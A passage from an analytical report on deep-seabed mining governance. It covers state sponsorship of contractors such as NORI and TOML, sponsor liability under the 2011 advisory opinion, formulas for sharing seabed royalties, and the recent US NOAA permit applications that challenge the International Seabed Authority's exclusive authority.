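American companies could use the Seabed Authority's system even though their government stayed out of it. From 2013, Lockheed's British subsidiary explored part of the Pacific under a contract with the Authority, with Britain as its sponsor. Sponsorship is a member state's formal commitment to supervise a contractor. Every private company needs a sponsor, and a company that wants a reserved area needs one that is a developing state.

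### Why a company needs a state

The Convention binds the states that have joined it, and a company cannot join. In *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained that a state that sponsors a company owes duties under the Convention and must use its own law to make the company comply.

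To explore or mine the deep seabed, a company must have the nationality of a member state, or be effectively controlled by such a state or its nationals, and that state must sponsor it. If the company has the nationality of one state and another state or its nationals control it, both states must sponsor it. No government has to sponsor anyone, and a state that explores or mines on its own account needs no sponsor.

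### How foreign companies reached the reserved areas

The Enterprise has never had the money to use the sites that other miners gave up. Developing states, and companies that a developing state sponsors and effectively controls, may apply for them instead. In April 2008 the Authority received two such applications. One came from Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), sponsored by Nauru, an island country of about 12,000 people. The other came from Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd (TOML), sponsored by Tonga.

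NORI received four blocks of seabed and TOML six. According to Greenpeace International's *Inquiry on Potential Breaches by ISA Contractors* (2026), German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and French organisations, and a mainly eastern European consortium, had contributed these blocks along with their survey data. The two small states' companies therefore started with information that larger countries had paid to collect.

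The Canadian firm The Metals Company now wholly owns both companies. It acquired TOML in 2020, after TOML had obtained its contract. The parent's chief executive, Gerard Barron, is also a director of both subsidiaries. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining, but its evidence on ownership comes mostly from company filings and official registers.

Other developing states that have sponsored contractors in reserved areas include Kiribati, the Cook Islands, Jamaica, Singapore and China (Macchi, 2025, *Corporate Responsibility and Deep Seabed Mining*). Kiribati and the Cook Islands applied through state-owned companies. The Jamaican contractor belongs to the offshore engineering group Allseas, which also owns shares in The Metals Company. China qualifies because it still counts as a developing state, although it has the world's second-largest economy and could explore without a reserved area.

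### What Nauru asked in 2010

NORI and TOML asked the Authority to postpone their applications in 2009, and the following March Nauru proposed that the Authority seek a legal opinion. Nauru said it had neither the money nor the technology to mine and had to work with foreign companies, much as other poor countries rely on foreign investment. It had sponsored NORI assuming that it could limit its own liability. Nauru warned that a sponsor of seabed mining could face "losing more than it actually has", whereas a country that allows mining on land generally risks only what it already has, such as its own environment.

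The Authority's Council replaced Nauru's detailed questions with three general ones, about a sponsor's duties, its liability and the measures it must take. The Chamber heard nine states, turned down a request from Greenpeace and WWF to take part, and answered unanimously on 1 February 2011. The advisory opinion does not bind states, but delegates relied on it when they discussed sponsorship in 2026.

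The Chamber held that a sponsoring state owes **due diligence**. It must make the best possible efforts to ensure that its contractor follows the rules, but it does not guarantee that the contractor will. It must pass laws and enforce them, and riskier activities require greater diligence, so mining calls for more supervision than exploration.

A private agreement with the company is not enough, because outsiders may never see it and could not hold the state to it. The Chamber also said a sponsor's laws should be in force for as long as the contract is. Tonga passed its seabed minerals law in 2014 and Nauru in 2015, years after the companies they sponsored had begun exploring.

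Sponsors also have direct obligations, which they owe whatever the contractor does. The main ones are to:

- help the Authority control activities in the Area;
- take a precautionary approach, which means acting on plausible signs of serious harm before the science is settled;
- apply the best environmental practices;
- see that the contractor assesses the environmental impact of its plans;
- make sure that the contractor can pay for emergency measures, or help the Authority if it cannot;
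- give victims of pollution a way to claim compensation in the sponsor's courts.

The Chamber found that the Convention gives developing states such as Nauru several advantages, including the reserved areas, but does not generally reduce their responsibilities as sponsors. If poor states could supervise less strictly, companies from rich states would set up subsidiaries there to escape tougher rules. The Chamber warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", a phrase that recalls the flags of convenience under which shipowners register vessels in lenient countries. It allowed one partial exception for the duty of precaution, which depends on a state's capabilities. Those capabilities are judged by the state's scientific and technical knowledge, so being poor is not in itself an excuse.

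### When the contractor cannot pay

A contractor must pay for all the damage its wrongful acts cause. Its sponsor is liable for that damage only if the sponsor failed in its own duties and a claimant proves that this failure helped cause the harm. If the contractor has already paid in full, the sponsor owes nothing.

Suppose a company sponsored by Nauru ignores its operating rules and releases waste over a neighbouring contractor's site, causing $400 million in damage. The company is a subsidiary with only $50 million in assets and insurance. The outcome depends on what Nauru did:

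| Situation | Company pays | Nauru owes | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru had suitable laws and enforced them | $50 million | Nothing | $350 million |
| Nauru missed an inspection, but nobody can prove that this led to the damage | $50 million | Nothing | $350 million |
| Nauru missed an inspection that would have prevented the damage | $50 million | Up to $350 million | Whatever Nauru cannot pay |

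In the third case Nauru could owe more than its economy produces in a year. The victims would be worse off if the company broke no rule and the damage happened anyway. Macchi notes that the company would not be liable either, which would leave the whole $400 million uncovered unless the company's insurance paid.

Some states had argued that the sponsor should cover any losses the contractor could not. The Chamber rejected this reading and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for such losses. A 2019 draft of the mining code includes a compensation fund, but the code is unfinished. Another remedy would be to make the parent company liable for its subsidiary. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that the Council discussed written statements of parent company liability in March 2026 but left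 the matter unresolved.

It is also unclear who could claim compensation for damage to the Area itself. No article expressly gives the Authority this right, though the Chamber thought the Authority might have it because it acts on behalf of mankind.

The opinion gave Nauru most of what it needed, and NORI received its exploration contract that July. Nauru would not have to pay for its contractor's mistakes as long as it passed and enforced suitable laws. But this rule leaves the loss with whoever suffers the damage, which could be another poor island state that depends on fishing.

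### What the sponsors receive

Nauru and Tonga both revised their agreements with The Metals Company in 2025. The main terms appear in The Metals Company's *TMC the metals Co Inc. Commitments Disclosure*, part of its annual report for that year:

| | Nauru | Tonga |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for nodules recovered under a contract with the Authority | $2 a tonne, adjusted for inflation | $2 a tonne, adjusted for inflation |
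| Annual administration fee | Up to $500,000 at first | $90,000, rising by up to 5 per cent a year |
| "Continuity" payments | Possible; no amount stated | Possible; no amount stated |
| Shares | Warrants to buy shares in the parent company | None mentioned |

Neither country has received anything for nodules yet. A mine producing three million tonnes a year, the size the MIT economists modelled in 1978, would pay Nauru $6 million a year, or about $500 for each inhabitant. That income would be useful to a small country but would not transform it. The metal would mostly benefit others. Under agreements from 2012, the Swiss commodities company Glencore can buy, at market prices, half the copper and nickel that The Metals Company produces at its own plant from NORI's nodules.

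The continuity payments may be worth much more. Greenpeace International quotes clauses from the two agreements that seem to describe these payments. Nauru is to receive extra money "if, and only if" another subsidiary of The Metals Company obtains an American permit and starts commercial mining under it. Tonga's clause is similar but applies only to mining inside TOML's contract area. The Metals Company applied for American permits a month before Nauru signed.

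Duncan Currie, a lawyer for the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, estimates Nauru's payments under this clause at $265 million initially and up to $515 million, according to the Island Times' *Nauru could earn millions after backing U.S. deep sea mining pathway*. His coalition opposes seabed mining, and the company's annual report gives no figure to compare. If he is right, the lower sum equals about 44 years of nodule payments from the three-million-tonne mine.

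Greenpeace treats the clauses as evidence that NORI and TOML were preparing to profit from unlawful mining. A more charitable explanation for the two governments' part is that the company could have moved to the American system and left them with nothing, so they had good reason to insist on compensation. But the clause still creates a conflict of interest, because Nauru has a duty to help the Authority control mining in the Area and now stands to earn a large sum if its contractor's sister company mines there without the Authority's approval.

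### Who controls the contractor

The Convention does not define "effective control", and the words allow at least two tests. Under a regulatory test, a state controls a company if the company is registered there and subject to its laws. Under an economic test, control belongs to whoever owns the company, finances it and appoints its directors. Macchi reports that the Authority has mainly used the regulatory test, which lets a multinational choose its sponsor by choosing where to register a subsidiary.

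Nauru controls NORI under the regulatory test, but a Canadian company controls it under the economic test. If the economic test applied, NORI would also need Canada's sponsorship, and it could lose its claim to a reserved area because Nauru would no longer be the state in control.

In July 2026 the Council discussed a draft standard from a working group led by the Netherlands and Canada, the home of The Metals Company. The group calls its approach "factual" rather than regulatory or economic. The Authority's experts would examine who can actually direct the contractor. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that delegates supported the approach but disagreed about which facts should count.

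One regional group wanted the experts to consider ownership, voting rights, financing and anyone who influences major decisions, and to repeat the review throughout the contract. Another delegate described a foreign parent that overrules the instructions of the state where its subsidiary is registered. One delegation, however, asked for respect for each country's right to set its own company law. Another complained that the draft heavily emphasized corporate arrangements and asked how it would take account of the sponsor's regulatory powers. Some also worried that demands for evidence would impose new costs on developing countries. The Council reached no decision, and the group is continuing its work between sessions.

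There is a strong case for considering ownership, because a state can fine a subsidiary or withdraw its sponsorship but may have little power over a parent abroad that owns the equipment and makes the decisions. The regulatory test also makes the condition of effective control almost meaningless for reserved areas, since any company registered in the sponsoring state would meet it. But a pure ownership test would exclude most countries that cannot finance a mine themselves, and the Convention requires states to promote those countries' participation.

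### Participation or rented access

Nauru's president, David Adeang, has called the company a "trusted and respectful" partner and their arrangement a possible model for other developing states, as quoted in Scoop's *Nauru, Metals Company revise deep sea mining agreement*. Sponsorship has given Nauru political influence. Nauru's question led to the main legal ruling on sponsors' duties, and in 2021 it formally requested that the Authority finish the mining code within two years.

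Nauru's commercial role is much smaller. The published terms give it no ownership of NORI, and the warrants would let it buy shares only in the parent. The company promises to keep an office in Nauru and pay for training and community projects, but according to the annual report, these promises apply during periods when the company is making continuity payments. Nauru also cannot leave at will, because the agreement stays in force unless both sides end it or one of them has grounds to do so under its terms, such as a serious breach.

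The Maui Nui Makai Network, an observer group from Hawaii, told the Council in July 2026 that the present rules could let contractors manipulate Pacific island states, because some of those states lack the means to control the contractors. This is a fair concern, but it is somewhat patronising to assume that Nauru did not understand the bargain. It identified the financial risk before most other governments did, and the 2025 agreement suggests that it negotiated hard.

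On the terms published so far, Nauru and Tonga are closer to renting out access than to taking part in mining. They mainly contribute their eligibility for reserved areas, and receive fees and a modest payment per tonne in return. State-owned contractors, such as those of Kiribati and the Cook Islands, give a government more say, but they still need outside money and technology to mine. A stricter test of control could end the renting of reserved areas, but it would probably leave many of them unused unless someone also financed the Enterprise or companies owned by developing states.

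## Equitable sharing: how seabed revenue would be divided

Nauru and Tonga negotiated their $2 a tonne privately, as sponsors. Other countries' claim to seabed revenue depends on Article 140's promise of equitable sharing. The International Seabed Authority has adopted no rules for carrying out that promise, although its Finance Committee began substantive work on them in 2018. According to the Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), the committee was still discussing in July 2026 whether to distribute the money directly or indirectly.

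*The ISA's approach to equitable benefit sharing* (Gu, 2026) describes both sharing rules and the unfinished mining code as preconditions for mining. Article 140 does not expressly require sharing rules to come first, and the committee expects the first years' revenue to go on the Authority's running costs in any case.

### From the royalty to the pool

Most of the money would come from royalties, although the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) also mentions other payments by miners. A royalty is a percentage of the value of the metal a company recovers, owed even in years when the company makes a loss. The Authority has not set the rate. In 2019, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled a royalty of 2 per cent in a mine's early years and 6 per cent after that, and later estimates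 use the same figures.

The Authority must cover its running costs first. Member states now pay for these through annual contributions, and the Finance Committee has recommended a combined budget of $30.7 million for 2027 and 2028. In the International Seabed Authority's *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021), the committee suggested treating real increases in the budget as advances to be repaid later from mining revenue. This would help the Authority hire inspectors before mining began. It would also mean that refunds, mostly to the rich countries that contribute most, came before payments to poor countries.

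Next, the Council decides how much to set aside for the assistance fund, which compensates developing countries whose mineral exports suffer from seabed mining. The Authority could also give money to the Enterprise. Whatever remains is available for sharing. Article 173 lists sharing as one of several permitted uses of this money, and no rule guarantees developing states a minimum payment.

The committee limited the shares to member states because it thought paying other countries would be unfair to members who had supported the Authority for years. This argument is weaker because not every member had paid its dues. By the committee's July 2026 meeting, 49 were at least two years behind and six had never paid. Gu reads Article 140 as including states outside the Convention. The article also mentions peoples without self-government, but the committee could not see how the Authority would make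 sure that money reached them.

### Population, income and aversion to inequality

The committee found two reasons for sharing in Article 140. If the seabed belongs to everyone, each person has an equal claim, and a country's share should follow its population. If the purpose is also to help poor countries, the share should rise as income falls. The committee's "original formula" multiplies a country's population share by a weight for its income:

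Sᵢ = wᵢPᵢ / Σ wⱼPⱼ, where wᵢ = (Ȳ / Yᵢ)^η

The symbols mean:

- Sᵢ: the share of the pool that goes to country i;
- Pᵢ: country i's share of the population of all member states;
- Yᵢ: its gross national income per person;
- Ȳ: the average income per person across all members;
- wᵢ: the resulting weight for income;
- η (the Greek letter eta): the degree of aversion to inequality;
- Σ: the sum over all members j, which makes the shares add up to 100 per cent.

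When η is 0, income does not affect a country's weight. When it is 1, a country with half the average income gets a weight of 2, and when it is 2, the same country gets a weight of 4. The committee used 1, treating the UN's scale of contributions, under which rich countries pay more, as evidence of how much redistribution governments already accept.

A second version adds a floor and a ceiling, so that no country gets less than 0.01 per cent or, on the 2021 figures, more than 16.31 per cent. The third, the "geometric mean" formula, takes square roots, which narrows the gap between large and small shares:

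Sᵢ = √(wᵢPᵢ) / Σ √(wⱼPⱼ)

Suppose there are only three members and a royalty pool of $120 million. The large country has 100 million people and an income of $4,000 a head. The small country has 4 million people and $1,000 a head, and the rich country has 16 million people and $64,000 a head. The payments, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Formula and value of η | Large country | Small country | Rich country |
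|---|---|---|---|
| Original, η = 0 | 100 | 4 | 16 |
| Original, η = 1 | 102.6 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| Original, η = 2 | 73.1 | 46.8 | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean, η = 0 | 75 | 15 | 30 |
| Geometric mean, η = 1 | 80 | 32 | 8 |
| Geometric mean, η = 2 | 65.8 | 52.6 | 1.6 |

The second row comes from dividing each population in millions by income in thousands of dollars, which gives 25, 4 and 0.25. Average income cancels out because it appears in every country's weight. The three numbers add up to 29.25, so the small country gets 4/29.25 of the pool, or $16.4 million. The geometric mean formula uses the square roots of these numbers, which are 5, 2 and 0.5, so the small country gets 2/7.5 of the pool, or $32 million.

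The square root helps small countries, whether or not they are poor. With η at 1, people in the large country each receive sixteen times as much as people in the rich one under the original formula, which matches the gap in their incomes. Under the geometric mean formula, they receive 80 cents and 50 cents each, respectively.

The same thing happens with real countries. India has about a fifth of the members' combined population. The original formula would give it 27.7 per cent of the pool, and the geometric mean formula would give it 7.2 per cent. Tuvalu would get 0.0125 per cent under the geometric mean formula. From a $500 million pool, Tuvalu would get $62,500, or nearly $6 for each of its roughly 11,000 people. India would get less than three cents per person, even though Tuvalu's income per head was almost three times India's.

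The committee nevertheless found that the geometric mean formula produced the lowest inequality and the greatest social welfare, though not by much. It compared the shares of states, so cutting India's share counted as an improvement. Someone who takes "mankind" to mean people rather than states would have reason to prefer the original formula.

The committee also found, apparently to its surprise, that raising η made the distribution less equitable. The three-country example suggests why. With η at 2, the original formula gives the small country 39 per cent of the money, although it has 3 per cent of the people.

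High weights also make the result depend on poor statistics. The committee lists Somalia's income as $107 a head, which gives it 3.2 per cent of the pool under the geometric mean formula, slightly more than Pakistan. If the true figure were $400, Somalia's share would fall by about half. The committee's table also mistakenly gives the Democratic Republic of the Congo 0.10 per cent under the original formula, when the population and income figures beside it produce about 6.5 per cent.

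The Authority's online calculator shows each member its payment under every formula. This openness is admirable, but it removes the uncertainty that, according to Buchanan and Tullock's theory, helps people agree on rules.

### What a typical country would receive

The most detailed recent estimate comes from Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet (2026), in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a study that Greenpeace International commissioned. They assumed six nodule mines in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, three opening in 2028 and three in 2031, and each eventually producing three million tonnes a year. Miners would pay the 2 and 6 per cent royalties from the MIT model. The Authority would keep $13 million a year for its costs and put a quarter of its royalties into compensation. The results, in millions of 2018 dollars a year, were:

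| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of metal | 5,550 | 12,600 | 16,050 |
| Royalties | 111 | 504 | 963 |
| Left to share after costs and compensation | 70 | 365 | 709 |
| Average African state | 0.34 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Brazil | 2.3 | 12.2 | 23.6 |
| Average Pacific island state | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Even at full production, the pool would be less than a fiftieth of the annual income Pardo predicted in 1967, adjusted for inflation. Zambia would receive $2.8 million a year, or 0.014 per cent of its current GDP. Nauru would receive about $200,000 from the pool, but $6 million for sponsoring a single mine of the same size.

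Greenpeace opposes mining, but the study's totals are, if anything, too high. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet tripled a 2023 estimate that Daniel Wilde and colleagues made for two mines. This assumes that four more mines would not lower metal prices, although Wilde and colleagues expected even two to lower the price of manganese. The opening date of 2028 looks unrealistic without a mining code, but a delay would postpone the payments without reducing them.

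The compensation figure matters more than the Authority's costs. Wilde and colleagues chose 25 per cent for illustration, and at full production it would take $241 million a year out of the pool. A copper exporter such as Zambia could gain or lose much more from the size of the compensation fund than from the sharing formula.

The study's country shares are less reliable than its totals. They follow a formula that the economist Dale Squires proposed to the Finance Committee in 2025. It combines population, vulnerability to shocks and a weight for unfair inequality. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet calculated this weight by predicting each country's income from circumstances largely outside its control, such as schooling and health, and dividing the result by the world average. As they apply it, the weight seems to work backwards, because a country with better circumstances gets a larger share. South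 Africa receives slightly more than the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has many more people and is far poorer. Under the committee's geometric mean formula, the Congo's share would be 3.5 per cent instead of 1.3, or about $25 million a year at full production instead of $9 million. The African averages are therefore probably too low, though $25 million would still be only about 23 cents for each Congolese.

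Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet also point out that mining companies would keep 94 to 98 per cent of the revenue, though they acknowledge that this is before the costs of ships, processing plants and crews. They do not estimate profits, and they leave out an "equalisation measure" under discussion at the Authority, an extra charge intended for miners who pay little tax at home.

Doubling the royalty would give Fiji only about $1.4 million a year at full production, and the 1994 Agreement limits how far governments could raise it, because miners' payments must stay within the range that mines on land pay. Each country's share would be small mainly because about 170 members would divide the pool.

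### Cheques or a common fund

The Finance Committee had reached much the same conclusion in 2021. It warned that even with $500 million to distribute, some members would receive so little that the benefits of the common heritage "may be dissipated". A UN report had made this point in 1971 and suggested spending the early revenue on a few important programmes. The committee proposed a seabed sustainability fund, which the Authority renamed the Common Heritage Fund in 2024. The fund would pay for deep-sea research, training and other projects, instead of direct payments or alongside them.

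The argument for a fund is strongest in the early years. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet expect $70 million a year from the first three mines. Divided equally, that would give each member about $400,000, a negligible amount for most national budgets. A fund could instead spend the whole $70 million, more than four times the Authority's annual budget, on deep-sea science. But much of this research would be most useful before mining starts, when there is no revenue to pay for it. The committee therefore considered borrowing against future royalties, which would leave the fund in debt if the mines never opened.

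A fund could also save for later generations. Mining leaves them fewer nodules, which grow too slowly to be replaced on any human timescale. The committee noted that invested royalties could keep producing income after mining ends. How much to save depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less future benefits count than present ones. Economists advising the Authority recommended 3.75 per cent a year after inflation. At that rate, $100 of benefit fifty years from now counts as about $16 today, which gives little reason to save.

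A large advantage of direct payments is that poor countries can decide for themselves what they need. Some committee members doubted that a research fund would give developing states the particular consideration that Article 140 requires. Gu accepts that a fund could stop governments from spending the money on armed conflict, for example, but worries that the Authority would gain control at the expense of the states and peoples named in the Convention. In July 2026 the committee discussed setting objectives or conditions for how states spend money from the fund, which would be a compromise between the two.

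There is also reason to doubt that the Authority is ready to run a large fund. In the same report, the committee expressed "grave concern" about some of the secretariat's answers to its questions. It noted that the budget included a withdrawal of $1.6 million from the Authority's research endowment, although the Assembly had authorised at most $400,000 a year until 2026. It asked for precise information in future on how the secretariat uses all its funds.

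The 2021 report suggested doing both, with the Council deciding each year how much to put in the fund and how much to pay out. This seems sensible if the balance shifts as revenue grows. But a fund that starts with all the money would have staff and grant recipients with an interest in keeping the money there, so governments would do better to agree in advance when direct payments begin.

### The outer continental shelf

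The Authority has a second possible source of money to share. The Convention allows coastal states to extend their continental shelves beyond 200 nautical miles, which shrank the Area. In return, Article 82 requires them to pay over part of what they produce there, mainly oil, gas and minerals.

The state owes nothing for a site's first five years of production. It owes 1 per cent of the value or volume of production in the sixth year, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7 per cent in the twelfth year, where it stays. A developing state that is a net importer of a mineral is exempt from payments on it. An oil field that produced $1 billion worth of oil a year for twenty years would generate $840 million in total payments. From the twelfth year, it would generate $70 million a year, about as much as the first three nodule mines would leave for sharing. Oil companies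 already know how to work in deep water, so these payments may well arrive before any royalty on nodules.

The rules for sharing this revenue are somewhat clearer than those in Article 140. It goes to parties to the Convention, with preference for developing states, especially the least developed and the landlocked. The Finance Committee concluded that any of its formulas would work if the weights were adjusted, but governments have not agreed how much preference each group should get.

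The Authority's role is also narrower, because it only passes the money on. According to the committee's 2021 report, the Authority may not use Article 82 payments for its budget, the compensation fund or a sustainability fund, although it could probably charge for its administrative costs. The distinction has since become less clear, because a consultant's plan for the Common Heritage Fund, which the committee considered in July 2026, also covers the administration of Article 82 money. Gu is right to urge caution, because Article 82 gives a landlocked country such as Chad a claim to a payment, and a place in a training programme would be a poor substitute.

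### Knowledge, or nodules left on the seabed

Article 140 refers to "financial and other economic benefits", so it covers more than money. The Finance Committee argues that the Convention gives non-monetary benefits equal weight. In the Committee's view, these include scientific knowledge, training, and even the existence of rules that prevent a free-for-all on the seabed.

Knowledge is the most convincing of these benefits, because the Authority can give it to every country without dividing it. But countries without research ships or marine scientists can make little use of a database, so training has to come with it. Counting the rules themselves as a benefit goes too far, because it would mean the Authority had met part of its duty to share on the day it opened, before any poor country had received anything. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet make a fair distinction between governments that choose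 research because they value it and those that settle for it because there is too little money to share.

They also argue that the likely payments are too small to justify mining, and call for a moratorium. Article 140 only partly supports this position. The duty to share covers benefits "derived from activities in the Area", which means exploration and mining, so it excludes the value of an undisturbed seabed, as the study acknowledges. But Article 140 also requires any mining to benefit mankind as a whole, without requiring that mining take place. The Finance Committee wrote in 2021 that the present generation could provide for future ones by investing some of the royalties or by leaving an equitable share of the minerals in place.

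Because the payments are small, it would take very little damage from mining to leave some countries worse off. The Marshall Islands earns about $31 million a year from selling access to its tuna. Its share of royalties from six mines at full production would be $111,000, so if mining reduced the tuna income by even half a per cent, the country would lose more than it gained in royalties. Small payments do not by themselves show that mining would be harmful, however, since people everywhere might gain from cheaper metal.

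## Exclusive authority: the unfinished mining code and US permits since 2025

All the formulas for sharing seabed revenue assume that the Seabed Authority licensed the mine. A company that mined the Area with only an American permit would owe the Authority no royalty. Sharing therefore depends on the Authority's claim that it has exclusive authority to license mining in the Area.

The claim to exclusive authority covers minerals but not fishing, shipping or cables, and it excludes coastal states' own seabed. The Authority's members accepted the claim when they joined the Convention, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they reaffirmed it in July 2026. The United States never joined, so the claim can bind it only through customary law, which is the claim's least secure basis.

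The Authority has also never licensed a mine. In 2000 it adopted rules on exploring for nodules, and it later did the same for two other kinds of deposit, but it has not finished the rules for commercial mining.

### Nauru's two-year deadline

In June 2021 Nauru's president, Lionel Aingimea, told the Authority that NORI intended to apply for a mining contract. His letter invoked the two-year rule, the clause of the 1994 Agreement that lets a sponsor give the Council two years to finish the mining rules. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application on the basis of the Convention, the Agreement and any rules it has adopted provisionally.

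Members disagree about what those words require. Some think the Council must approve the application, while others think it only has to consider the application and may reject it. The second reading fits the word "consider" better. In practice the difference may be small, because the 1994 voting rules make it hard for the Council to reject an application that the Authority's experts have recommended. A few supportive governments could therefore prevent the rejection of such an application, even without a mining code.

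The deadline passed on 9 July 2023, and that month the Council set a new target of 2025, which it also missed. It had already said that nobody should mine commercially without rules, but it did not settle what it would do if a company applied anyway. No company has applied under the clause, and in July 2026 African delegates were still discussing which standards the Authority would need before the first mining application.

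### The countries that want to wait

Nauru's deadline probably helped opponents of mining organise. In June 2022 Palau, Fiji and Samoa launched an alliance for a moratorium, and later that year President Macron called for a complete ban. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a ban, a moratorium or a "precautionary pause", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. That is more than a quarter of the Authority's members.

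Their main argument is that nobody knows enough about the deep sea to judge the damage. Scientists at the July meeting said it is not known how far the effects would spread, how they would add up, whether ecosystems would recover or whether most safeguards would work. Vanuatu asked the Assembly to consider how to judge whether the evidence is adequate, and the discussion covered the difference between the "best available science" and sufficient evidence. The difference matters because a regulator can always rely on the best available science, even when it is poor.

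The Council must adopt mining rules by consensus, so any of its 36 members can hold up the code, including France and Germany, which both support a pause. But supporters of a moratorium lack the votes to impose one, and delaying the code is a risky way to stop mining because, under the two-year rule, an unfinished code does not clearly prevent a company from applying.

China, Russia, India and Japan argued in July 2026 that finishing the rules should come before a general review of the Authority's work. In March, China had said that adopting them early was essential to confidence in the Authority.

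### What was still unsettled in 2026

The Council finished its second reading of the draft rules in July 2025. In March 2026 it made enough progress on environmental management and monitoring to take them off its list of outstanding problems. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates still disagreed about whether the code should cover only nodules or every mineral in the Area. They also left open what contractors may keep confidential, what rights nearby coastal states have, and how to protect shipwrecks and other cultural heritage.

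In July delegates made progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and rules against monopolies. They still had to set limits on harms such as turbidity, noise and toxic metals, and Brazil complained that there was too little science to define some of them. Delegates also disagreed about whether they could put a price on environmental damage, and an observer asked how anyone could "quantify what we do not yet know".

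Compensating countries that mine on land could be the most expensive problem. Oceans North, an environmental group, cited a consultants' report which found that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. If each lost only $200 million, compensating them in full would take $800 million a year of the $963 million in royalties that Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet expect from six mines at full production, leaving $163 million for all other countries.

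The chair of the Authority's expert commission reported that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than they had planned, which they blamed on the lack of mining rules.

### The American permits

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up seabed mining in American waters and in the Area. The order also directed officials to study an international benefit-sharing mechanism. Five days later The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) under the 1980 Act that Congress had passed as a stopgap.

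NOAA had little recent experience applying this law. In July 2026, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* listed only two exploration licences, both held by Lockheed Martin since 1984, and no commercial mining permits.

NOAA's old regulations required a company to hold an exploration licence before it applied for a mining permit. *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a final rule NOAA issued in January, lets a company apply for both at once. NOAA argued that the Act had never required two stages, and that in the 1980s it had reserved a place in its regulations for a combined process once the industry matured. NOAA now considers the industry ready, although nobody has yet run a commercial mine in the Area. It received 24,441 comments on the change, of which 24,156 expressed general opposition. Most of these were duplicates or came from organised campaigns, but even among the 1,736 individual written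 submissions, opponents outnumbered supporters by about seven to one.

The Metals Company now has two applications, both for parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone:

| | USA-A | USA-B |
|---|---|---|
| What it seeks | Exploration licence and commercial mining permit | Exploration licence only |
| History | Combined application of March 2026 replaced an earlier one for exploration alone | Unchanged by the combined application |
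| Certification | Decision expected by mid-December 2026 | Granted on 26 May 2026 |
| Licence or permit | None yet | None yet |

Certification means NOAA has found the applicant eligible. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Permit applications and consultation requests deep seabed hard minerals mining* (2026) shows that NOAA had certified USA-B but had not decided whether to issue the licence.

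Reports differ on what NOAA will decide in December. *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), a Reuters item in Marine Technology News, describes a decision on the licence and permit themselves. Hupp (2026), in *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations*, summarises an investor call three days later, on which the company said NOAA would decide only on certification, with the final environmental review and more public comment to follow. The second account is more likely right because it matches the order in which NOAA has handled USA-B. NOAA had announced no decision by early December.

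On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA over the certification of USA-B. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says that NOAA published none of the relevant documents, such as studies of the likely effects, before it certified the application. The case concerns American procedure, so a victory for the groups could delay the licence without deciding whether the United States may issue one. NOAA may have learned from its handling of USA-B. In August it put the USA-A application online for a 60-day comment period, according to its notice *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026).

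Other companies are following. On 4 December Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced that NOAA had found its application for an exploration licence fully compliant. The areas companies have claimed under American law are now similar in size to those the Authority has licensed, according to *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (The Maritime Executive, 2026).

### Leases in American waters are a separate matter

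In November 2026 the United States also held its first auction of deep-sea mineral leases, off American Samoa. That seabed is within US jurisdiction and outside the Area, so common heritage does not apply to it. The Interior Department manages these leases under a different law. One company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*), or about 19 cents an acre.

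The Northern Miner's *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the federal fisheries agency's approval before the seabed auction. At the end of the month, a federal court found that regulators had failed to assess the risks to endangered marine life, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026). These rulings enforce American environmental law and do not affect the Authority's claim over the Area.

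### How the Authority responded

The Metals Company announced its plan to seek US permits in March 2025, just before the last day of a Council session. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned the next day that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

In January 2026, following a Council decision, she wrote to 21 exploration contractors to ask about anything that might breach their contracts, including their duty to accept the Authority's control. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, none reported anything. Two added that the request itself was unlawful because the Authority's expert commission already had a procedure for monitoring them.

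The inquiry into NORI and TOML is difficult because their American sister company, rather than either of them, applied to NOAA. To find a breach, the Authority would have to link the two contractors to that application. Greenpeace argues that the data link them, because the contractors surveyed the site under their contracts with the Authority and the American application used the results. *The Metals Company’s seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone* reports that the company has given the Authority's public database biological and geochemical data from 2013 to 2022. Publishing the data makes them available to everyone, but it does not settle whether a contractor may help its parent mine outside the system.

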